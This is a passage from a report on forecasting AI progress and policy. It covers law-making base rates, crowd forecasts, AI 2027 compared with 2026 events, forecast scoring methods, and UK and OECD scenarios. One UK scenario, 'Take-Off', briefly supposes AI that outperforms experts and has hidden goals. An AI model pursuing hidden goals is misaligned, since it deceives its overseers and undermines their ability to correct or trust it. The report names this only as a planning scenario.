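A forecast's effect on events is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. US Vice President JD Vance has read AI 2027, for example, but that doesn't show whether it affected any decision.

### Base rates for laws and government projects

Forecasters can estimate how long a new law will take by looking at how long earlier ones took. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed some to December 2027 and the rest to August 2028. Even the earlier group will have taken more than six and a half years from proposal to effect. At that pace,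 an equally ambitious EU law proposed in 2027 would not apply until late 2033.

US states have moved much faster. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, took effect within a year of its introduction. Estimates of how long a law will take therefore vary widely depending on whether the forecaster uses the EU or California as the comparison. These cases also include only laws that passed, so a forecaster estimating the probability that a particular bill becomes law also has to count the many bills that failed.

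One-off decisions are harder still. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney estimated the chance that a US government-led project will build and acquire the first AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, assuming it is developed in the US by 2035. They count a project as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop training and acquires the final model for its own purposes. They showed participants data on whether past innovations, such as the computer and the atomic bomb, came from government-led or private projects.

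The six professional forecasters gave an average of 28% and the five policy experts 40%, or 34% overall. The most likely form was a government-led consortium, at 14%, while a nationalised company was at only 4%. The average participant's 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. That width reflects real uncertainty, but officials can conclude from it only that they should prepare for both public and private projects. History doesn't narrow the range much, because people disagree about whether advanced AI is more like the atomic bomb or earlier AI breakthroughs.

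### Question platforms and panels

Crowds forecast specific, near-term events well but struggle with the broad questions that policymakers care about, according to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, tried to solve this problem in its Foretell project. It wrote three scenarios for US–China tension over technology and broke them down into measurable indicators, such as trade between the two countries and the size of the Defense Department's AI grants. About 1,000 forecasters could then predict the indicators. This works as long as the indicators distinguish the scenarios, which somebody still has to judge.

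Changes in a crowd's forecast are easy to misread. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, its crowd gave new US export controls on advanced AI a 56% chance in 2025 as of 31 July, but only 10% in early December. That looks like a dramatic change of opinion about Washington. But if the 56% had been spread evenly over the 154 days left in the year, the chance for the last 26 days would have been

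1 − 0.44^(26/154) ≈ 13%

Most of the fall was therefore just time running out.

The same crowd gave a 1% chance of federal legislation regulating AI before 2026. A forecaster could have been right on that question and still missed SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025 while the question was open.

LEAP's organisers have devoted one wave of their survey, Wave 9, to security and geopolitics. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, they asked experts when the US, UK or EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. On 12 June the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that this did not count because both models had already been released.

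The wording made the question checkable, but it also excluded an event most policymakers would have wanted to know about. The panelists who expected a late date had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company may publish it, and the order fits that reasoning.

A different weakness of opinion surveys is that they report how many people expect an outcome, not how likely those people think it is. The same is true of the votes on LEAP's 2030 scenarios. More than 80% of the Council on Foreign Relations' experts expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035, and only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. If the experts who expected fragmentation were each only 55% sure of it, the group would be close to undecided.

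Individual experts sometimes give a date but no probability. In *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026), McGuire predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 US presidential election. Gallup's poll on the country's most important problem would be a reasonable way to check this prediction, though McGuire notes that AI policy does not yet appear in it.

AI forecasters may help less here than elsewhere. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a LEAP report in which many panelists said AI struggles with geopolitical judgement, where data are sparse and depend on context.

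### War games and scripted governments

In a war game, or tabletop exercise, people play governments and companies and react to one another's moves. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 25 of these games. A game can produce a response that no single writer would have thought of. But the players aren't the people who will make the decisions, they have nothing at stake, and the organisers choose the rules.

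The share of games in which something happens is also a poor estimate of its probability. Even if every game were a perfect copy of reality, an event with a 10% chance of happening in each game would have a 7% chance of never happening in 25 games.

Narrative scenarios go further and script what each government does. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a workshop where one group wrote a story about an AI pause. In it, terrorists in 2026 use a language model to blackmail politicians in several countries. The scandal leads the US to propose a treaty banning the largest training runs, and China joins in return for access to AI chips. The story is useful for working out what a treaty would need, such as a way to track chips, but each added detail makes it less likely to come true. If a story has five steps, each 70% likely given the ones before, there is a 17% chance that all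 five happen. The workshop also collected probabilities, but each question drew only five or six answers on average, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative.

### AI 2027's governments and the real ones

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they aimed for predictive accuracy in AI 2027 and did not intend it as a recommendation, so it is fair to compare its political predictions with actual events. They considered the part up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, though mainly because they could extend technical trends that far.

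In the scenario, China starts nationalising AI research in mid-2026. It merges the best researchers into one group and sends most new chips to a site with enough power for the world's largest cluster. In reality, Chinese companies were still competing in late 2026. The Next Web reported a new model from Moonshot in October, and Bloomberg reported one from Alibaba in November. Epoch AI estimated that month that Huawei's site in Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest US one.

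AI 2027 did better on the US military. In the scenario, the Defense Department quietly begins contracting directly with the leading AI company in late 2026. OpenAI won a $200 million Defense Department contract in 2025, according to Stay Ahead in AI's *OpenAI Gets Drafted*, so the scenario was right about the direction but more than a year late. It was also wrong to expect a quiet relationship, since the Pentagon gave Anthropic a public ultimatum. Officials in the scenario first discuss nationalising the leading company in February 2027, a year after the real threat to compel an AI company by law.

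The scenario also has 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington in late 2026, when many fear for their jobs. People did protest against AI companies in 2026, but the demonstration described in Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* was against OpenAI's work for the military.

The scenario's omissions matter more. Its account of 2026 has no state AI laws, no US order restricting access to a model, no talks between the US and China about AI risk, and no company leaders asking for a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by one of AI 2027's co-authors, credits the scenario with predicting "something like the fight over Fable". That is generous, at least for the chapters set in 2026. But the broader prediction that the US government would come to treat leading AI models as a security matter has held up well.

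AI 2027 was less accurate about politics than about technology, which by Lifland and colleagues' estimate in August had advanced 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted. The story follows two national governments and one leading company, so it was likely to miss action by state legislatures or by several companies together. A single story can't include everything, though, so leaving an event out doesn't mean giving it no chance.

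### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, in which the US and China agree on a verified deal and delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario. *AI 2040* describes this scenario, Plan A, as "a recommendation, not a prediction", so 2040 is not the group's forecast.

It does contain forecasts. The 2030 date is a forecast of what would happen without the deal, and much of the rest describes what would follow from the deal. According to a footnote that one reader quotes, the group's economic model has world GDP growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with strict limits on AI and robots. Someone's view of that figure need not determine whether they support the deal or expect it to happen.

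The political part of Plan A is the most open to doubt. The same reader objected that the plan seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028, and that it neglects the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies, which it already has legal powers to do. These are good objections to Plan A as a forecast, but weaker ones to it as a proposal, because a proposal only has to be possible and worth attempting.

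The group has since questioned the order in Plan A, where international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that it may be better to start with domestic regulation. They think slower US progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker US models to learn from or steal.

### What anyone forecast about 2026

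The events of 2026 are a useful test because many of them were surprising and all have dates. The table lists each event beside the closest earlier forecast with a date or a probability.

| Event | Closest dated or probabilistic forecast |
|---|---|
| EU postpones duties for high-risk AI | None found |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | None found; RAND's crowd considered only federal law |
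| US order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | LEAP: 25% by 2028 for a narrower event |
| AI company leaders call for a slowdown | None found |
| White House accord with AI companies | None found |
| US–China dialogue on AI | None found |

Someone may have forecast one of these well on a platform or in private. But the published forecasts were mostly about federal laws, treaties and nationalisation, while much of what governments and companies did took other forms.

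From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, The Paypers reported in November. Illinois's law, signed in July, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Together these laws may affect the leading companies almost as much as a federal law would, because those companies all do business in both states.

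The call for a slowdown began with employees, more than 1,000 of whom asked the US government in July to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. The commitments that experts discussed in Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) had seemed remote a year earlier. One expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought a slowdown could be harder to achieve than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

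A company's public call for a slowdown is weak evidence that it will slow down, because each company has reason to wait for the others to go first. In November Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Four to six such waits would add up to a year's delay, if companies didn't make up the lost time in other ways.

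The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed on 29 September. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines would make good forecasting questions. If each company independently had a 90% chance (an invented figure) of meeting the first deadline, the chance that all six would meet it would be 53%.

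The US–China talks are harder to turn into forecasting questions. Axios reported in September that the two countries had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After a second meeting, in November, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A forecaster could ask whether the two countries will publish a text by the end of 2027, or whether they will use the incident channel, but "guardrails" is too vague to forecast.

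### Putting a slowdown into a forecast

A forecaster who expects some chance of a slowdown can include it explicitly. Suppose some AI milestone has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. (All these numbers are invented.) The overall chance is:

(70% × 70%) + (30% × 20%) = 49% + 6% = 55%

The result depends heavily on the last input:

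| Chance of a slowdown | Chance of the milestone by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 30% | 55% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 70% | 35% |

Each ten-point increase in the estimated chance of a slowdown lowers the final forecast by five points. Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology could therefore arrive at 65% and 45% only because one puts the chance of a slowdown at 10% and the other at 50%.

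A panel from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, estimated a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or required by law, delays TED-AI by at least a year (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, 2026). Some panelists thought that existing safety measures might already have caused a month of delay. They expected longer delays to need government action, which they considered more likely after a catastrophe caused by AI.

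The forecasters' estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year delay ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they disagreed about how quickly China would catch up and whether it would make a deal. Multiplying those estimates by the pooled 19% chance of a one-year delay gives a roughly 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay. A ten-year delay like the one in Plan A would be even less likely.

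When Oscar added the panel's forecast to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, the median dates for TED-AI moved back by seven to nine months. That shift is small compared with the decades separating the AI Futures Project from LEAP's experts, so expectations about policy probably explain little of that gap.

This calculation, like the invented example, assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AI progress is fast or slow. That may be wrong, because governments have less time to act if AI arrives quickly. Four of the panelists put the chance that the US government would impose even a month of delay at 25% to 30%, and four put it at 55% to 70%. Those who gave the lower estimates tended to expect TED-AI sooner.

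In the invented example, suppose that a slowdown has a 20% chance if the milestone is otherwise on course for 2030, and a 53% chance if it is not. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%, but the chance of the milestone by 2030 rises from 55% to 60%, because the slowdown happens mostly in cases where the milestone would miss 2030 anyway. If fast progress instead frightens governments into acting, and the two chances are 40% and 7%, the chance of the milestone by 2030 falls to 50%. Oscar expects the shortage of time to matter more than governments' fear, which would put the chance nearer 60%.

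## Scoring AI forecasts and revising them

Before a forecast about 2032 gets its final score in 2032, people can score the same forecaster's answers to questions that have already come due, compare events with any path the forecaster laid out, and look at how the forecast has changed. Several groups have done this for AI forecasts made since 2021. They mostly found that forecasters underestimated AI systems, but these results are weaker evidence about the 2030s than one would expect from the number of scored questions.

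### Scoring a single forecast

For N yes-or-no questions, the formula is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

with each outcome counted as 1 or 0. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. AI did so in September 2026, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is among the seven Millennium Prize Problems, as Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* With one question, the score is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86. The worst possible score is 1.

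One bad score doesn't prove bad judgement. Someone who gives 7% to 14 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen, and a calibrated forecaster would have an average Brier score of 0.065 across them (0.07 × 0.93). The Brier score barely distinguishes between very low probabilities when the event happens. A 1% forecast would have scored 0.98, not much worse than the 0.86 for the 7% forecast, although it rated the event only a seventh as likely. A logarithmic score, −ln(p), gives 2.7 for the 7% forecast and 4.6 for the 1% forecast, so it is more useful for rare events.

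Few people did much better than Todd. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences, the median date for a result like this was about 2054. It came less than two years after the survey. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Those forecasts score 0.81 and 0.64.

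Many of the panelists who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That rate, about 4% a year, implies a chance of roughly 9% between September 2025, when the survey closed, and the end of 2027, which is close to the median expert's 10%. But the rate came entirely from human mathematicians, so it was a poor guide to what AI would do. Panelists who gave high probabilities relied more on AI's recent progress in mathematics and on a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one of the problems.

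The wording of the question also affects the score. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the community behind Lean, a program that checks proofs, announced "full confidence" in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem. The mathematician Levent Alpöge worked on the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and the public record does not show which ideas were his and which were Claude's, according to Yicai's *黎曼猜想证明获认证* (2026). Claude's part counts as substantial help, but the proof would probably not satisfy Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast of the 17 people who answered that question was December 2035. The Clay Institute, which awards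 the prizes, still lists the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved because its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

Raw Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. Suppose one forecaster averages 0.05 on questions where everyone else averages 0.04, and another averages 0.20 where everyone else averages 0.26. The second has the worse raw score but probably more skill. Bastani and colleagues correct for this on ForecastBench by estimating how hard each question is, so that a poor score on a hard question counts less against a forecaster.

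### Scoring numbers, schedules and changes of mind

Many AI forecasts are quantities, such as a benchmark score or a company's revenue. LEAP scores each of a panelist's three values (the 25%, 50% and 75% points of the forecast) with a rule that Murphy and colleagues describe. If *q* is the probability that the outcome will fall below the stated value, then

penalty = q × (outcome − value) if the outcome is higher

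penalty = (1 − q) × (value − outcome) if the outcome is lower

Todd's median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 was 32%, and AI had reached 94% by September. For a median, *q* is 0.5, so the penalty is at least 0.5 × 62, or 31 points. If Todd's upper value, for which *q* is 0.75, had been 50% (an invented figure), its penalty would have been at least 0.75 × 44, or 33 points. Forecasters therefore incur penalties for ranges that are too narrow as well as for central guesses that are off.

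Prizes can undermine a good scoring rule. Murphy and colleagues note that large prizes for the top few forecasters encourage extreme forecasts, because someone trying to finish first among hundreds gains more from an extreme forecast that turns out to be right than from honestly forecasting 60%.

Some overconfidence can be detected before the outcome is known. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On one question, about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no outcome could fall within more than half of them. Carlini found the same overconfidence across the survey, among both enthusiasts and sceptics.

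A scenario with dates can be scored by comparing its pace with that of real events. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in their group's AI 2027. At a constant pace in that range, the automation of coding that the scenario places in early 2027 would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028, though a constant pace is a doubtful assumption for a scenario about acceleration. This is a good result for such an aggressive scenario, but the group scored its own work, and a single pace hides differences between topics. Revenue, for example, was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures.

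Revisions can be too large or too small as well as biased in one direction. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's squared changes should add up, on average, to the uncertainty they have removed:

expected sum of squared changes = p₀(1 − p₀) − p₁(1 − p₁)

Here p₀ is the first probability and p₁ the latest. A hypothetical forecaster goes from 50% to 80%, then 40%, then 70%. The squared changes add up to 0.34, but the uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.21. One question proves little, since surprising news can cause large swings. If the same thing happens across dozens of questions, the forecaster is overreacting, and if the changes are consistently too small, the forecaster is ignoring evidence. This test can be used years before the questions resolve.

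### What forecasters got right and wrong

The earliest of these results comes from a contest that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt organised from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Machine learning researchers improved in the second year, but superforecasters kept guessing too low.

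The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
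| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts look more accurate on AI, but across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. This is partly because the experts' higher expectations, which helped them on AI, hurt them on carbon capture. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

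Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules: assume no change, and extend the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about variables that change slowly or events that are unlikely, which favours simple rules.

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited 421 people to forecast 2025, mostly through social media and its newsletter. They were an unusual group. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analysed the results together with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project:

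| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
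| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results well, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and expected about three times as much public concern as there was. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Many respondents also underestimated growth, assuming revenue would grow two- to threefold when it grew about 4.8-fold from its true level at the end of 2024.

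Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose, giving the median forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

In the October 2026 review, three of Todd's five formal forecasts were inside the stated range and two were much too low. One of the low forecasts was for FrontierMath, where Todd's 32% was higher than most panelists' forecasts, but AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and it reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may turn out too high.

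Some bullish forecasts were better. In mid-2025, 2026 was the most likely year, at 41%, in a small play-money market called *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*. Others were too bullish. Epoch AI's analyst had thought a score of 75% by the end of 2025 was a reasonable forecast.

The forecast that AI would have little early effect on GDP and employment held up. Todd and most other forecasters had made it too, so it doesn't favour either side in the dispute about AI timelines. The pattern was similar in an older Metaculus tournament, where people underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated growth in computing power, publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis that Open Philanthropy published.

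Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher, and had marked only one of five settled predictions correct by August 2026. The misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code. The site picks the most publicized predictions, and its yes-or-no marks don't distinguish an event that comes six months late from one that never comes. Todd's method is fairer to forecasters who get the direction right, but it is also easier to pass.

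### What the scores can show about the 2030s

This record is good evidence that many forecasters, especially superforecasters, have underestimated benchmark progress. It is weaker evidence of how wrong they are about anything else, partly because so many of the misses have the same cause. Todd traces most of the low forecasts to two mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also did not appreciate that, on a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Either mistake would lower a forecaster's estimates on almost every question about AI ability.

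A formula from statistics shows how much this matters. If any two of *n* errors have a correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information about a forecaster's average bias as this many independent errors:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If errors have a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), four of them are equivalent to 1.6 independent errors, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two. The AI Digest's respondents gave 906 usable intervals, and about 77% of them contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. But the intervals cover only seven outcomes, five of them benchmark scores, so this is a smaller test of calibration than 906 independent intervals would be.

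Scoring early also introduces a bias. A question about whether AI will do something by 2040 can be answered "yes" in 2026 but not "no" until 2040. Scoring every question answered so far therefore counts too many successes and makes sceptics look worse than they are. Scorers can avoid this by scoring only questions whose deadline has passed, or by fixing a date beforehand and asking what each forecaster expected by then. By this rule, LEAP's 60% for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 should not yet count in the experts' favour, nor their 20% by 2030 against them.

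Forecasters' short-term accuracy has so far given little indication of whose long-term views are right. In the 2022 tournament, it had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.39).

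A forecaster who has been right for two years may also have been lucky. Suppose that 20% of forecasters have real insight into the pace of AI and get each year right 80% of the time, while the others are guessing and get it right half the time. (These figures are invented.) Among those who are right two years running, the share with real insight is:

(0.2 × 0.8²) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.5²) ≈ 39%

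Two years of accurate forecasts nearly double the chance that the forecaster has insight, but luck is still the more likely explanation. More years of forecasts help only if they test different things, such as how AI progresses once growth in computing power slows.

Some questions will not have a clear answer for decades, if ever. For these, LEAP's organisers are considering methods that compare a panelist's answer with other participants' answers. Such methods can reward care and discourage wild guesses. But if the whole panel is wrong in the same direction, as almost everyone was about mathematics, the methods will reward those who share the error.

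### How to revise a forecast

Scoring forecasts starts with a dated record in which each entry gives the exact event, the deadline, the probability, any conditions and a sentence or two of reasoning. A revision should be a new entry that leaves the old one in place, because people who already know the outcome tend to remember having expected it. Writing down the reasons makes it possible to spot a forecast that was right for the wrong reason. Carlini recommends making such predictions in public.

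A forecasting record needs some questions that can be scored soon. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away. A forecaster interested in society in 2032 should include questions about hiring, company revenue and new laws as well as benchmarks, because accurate benchmark forecasts did not come with accurate forecasts of revenue or public concern.

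Forecasters should also decide in advance what would change their minds, and by how much. An example is a controlled experiment in June 2027 that measures coding uplift. The fast, middle and slow versions of the coding-uplift formula predict about 11, 2.5 and 1.4 for that month. Suppose a forecaster writes down how likely each version is, and how likely a result between 2 and 3 would be if that version were right:

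| Version (date of the automated coder) | Probability before | Chance of a result between 2 and 3 | Probability after such a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (September 2027) | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Middle (late 2030) | 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Slow (early 2037) | 30% | 10% | 11% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two before it, scaled so that the column adds up to 100%. All the numbers except the dates are invented, and a real forecaster would argue over each of them. But arguing over them before the experiment makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result or exaggerate a modest one.

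Correcting a known bias is riskier, because it is easy to overcorrect. In the AI Digest survey, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 points too low before OpenAI announced its o3 model and about 10 points too high afterwards. OpenAI measured o3's score at about 25%, but Epoch AI later measured closer to 19%, so some of the overshoot may have come from trusting OpenAI's figure. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expectations also rose and then fell during 2025, as people in the industry hoped that training on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work and then became less optimistic.

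A partial correction is a reasonable compromise when the evidence is limited. Suppose a forecaster has assumed that task horizons double every seven months, but they have been doubling every four. If many independent errors support the correction, the forecaster should switch to four months. If only about two do, it makes sense to go halfway, to about 5.3 months (√(7 × 4), the midpoint on a logarithmic scale). Over two years, the horizon grows 11-fold at the seven-month rate, 64-fold at the four-month rate and 23-fold at the compromise rate. The forecaster can move further as new results come in.

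Before correcting for a past bias, forecasters should check whether they have already changed their method. Todd had fixed both mistakes by the end of 2025 and made more accurate forecasts afterwards, so a further adjustment for past pessimism would correct for the same mistakes twice. A correction should also apply only to the kind of question that revealed the bias. The evidence supports raising a superforecaster's forecasts of benchmark scores, but raising the AI Digest's forecasts of public concern about AI by the same factor would have made them less accurate.

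## Planning when no single forecast can be relied on

Forecasters can revise a forecast as soon as new evidence comes in, but the people who act on it often have to make commitments that last for years. Governments set some budgets several years ahead. A medical degree in Britain usually takes five years, and a nuclear power station can take well over ten to plan and build. The EU's duties for high-risk AI will take effect more than six and a half years after they were proposed. AI forecasts change much faster. Between August and November 2026, Lifland's forecast for the automation of AI research moved by at least two years.

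Even a perfectly calibrated forecast can be too spread out to plan around a single date. The invented forecaster from earlier has a median date of 2032 for some event, but gives each year from 2031 to 2040 only a 4% chance. Even if those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, a training programme that is useful only if the event happens between 2031 and 2033 has a 12% chance of being well timed. Planners therefore look for policies that do reasonably well over a wide range of outcomes, and many use scenarios to describe that range.

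### How the UK government builds scenarios

The Government Office for Science built its first set of AI scenarios in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. It began by listing five "critical uncertainties", which are factors that matter a great deal for the future of AI and are also very hard to predict. They were AI's capability, who owns and can access it, its safety, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. The office then narrowed down the possible futures:

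1. For each uncertainty, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2⁵, or 32, combinations.
2. It tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that did not make sense together, which left 13.
3. Experts voted for the five combinations they found most varied and informative, and the office turned each one into a story.

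The June 2026 revision uses six uncertainties because it separates job losses from the use of AI. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Firms using AI | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of mental tasks | A small proportion have integrated it | Losses in certain sectors and junior roles |
| Open Frontier | The same, but anyone can download models almost as good as the best | A sizeable minority | Considerable losses |
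| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most mental tasks | About half | Some losses and many new jobs |
| Transformation Economy | The same | The majority | Losses across much of office work |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks, and has hidden goals | Most | Widespread losses |

These scenarios all assume that the UK government takes no new action, so that officials can test policies against them. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the report on the original set, calls this approach "policy off" and acknowledges that it is implausible for the government to do nothing before 2030. GO-Science also deliberately left any largely benign future out of the original set. The scenarios are therefore gloomier than a forecast would be.

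Leaving policy out can also exaggerate the need for each new measure. If officials test two retraining schemes separately, each against a world with no new policies, both may look essential even though either would be enough. Departments should therefore also test their policies together.

### How the scenarios aged

GO-Science wrote the original scenarios quickly, for an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and warned that parts of them might soon become dated. They did not come out until April 2025. Fourteen months later the office had rewritten all of them. An annex to the revision matches each new scenario to its nearest predecessor:

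| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Use of AI from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Use of AI from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth takes its place |

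The scores are easy to misread because the scale has changed. A capability score of 1 in the new set still means AI substantially better than anything available in mid-2026. Even in Slow Burn, the scenario most pessimistic about AI progress, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Open Frontier's fall from 3 to 1 means that AI improves more slowly than the current trend, not that the office now expects weaker AI.

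Some changes came from rethinking the scenarios rather than from new events. The office raised the use of AI in the Transformation Economy scenario because it decided that mass job losses would require many more firms to adopt AI, which was as true in 2023 as in 2026. The list of uncertainties needed only small changes, but the evidence behind it and the stories needed a complete rewrite. A department using these scenarios to plan could reasonably keep the list for several years, but it should check the assumed capability levels at least once a year.

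The revision also removed the only scenario that combined very capable AI (a score of 5) with limited use (a score of 2). The Government Office for Science merged that scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, into Take-Off because the two overlapped on safety, but in Take-Off most firms use AI. The office acknowledges that high capability could coexist with low adoption if access is restricted or if law and culture discourage use, but none of its five scenarios now combines the two. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected something quite close to that combination, so a finance ministry would do well to add it back.

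### The OECD's four paths

The OECD published scenarios in February 2026 as a baseline for analysing how AI might develop and what effects it might have. They cover only AI's capabilities, in more detail than the British set. Nine indicators rate abilities such as language, creativity and robotic intelligence on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The table shows four of these indicators and the length of software task that AI would complete half the time in mid-2030.

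| Scenario | Language | Problem solving | Knowledge, learning and memory | Robotic intelligence | Software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in late 2024 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | – |
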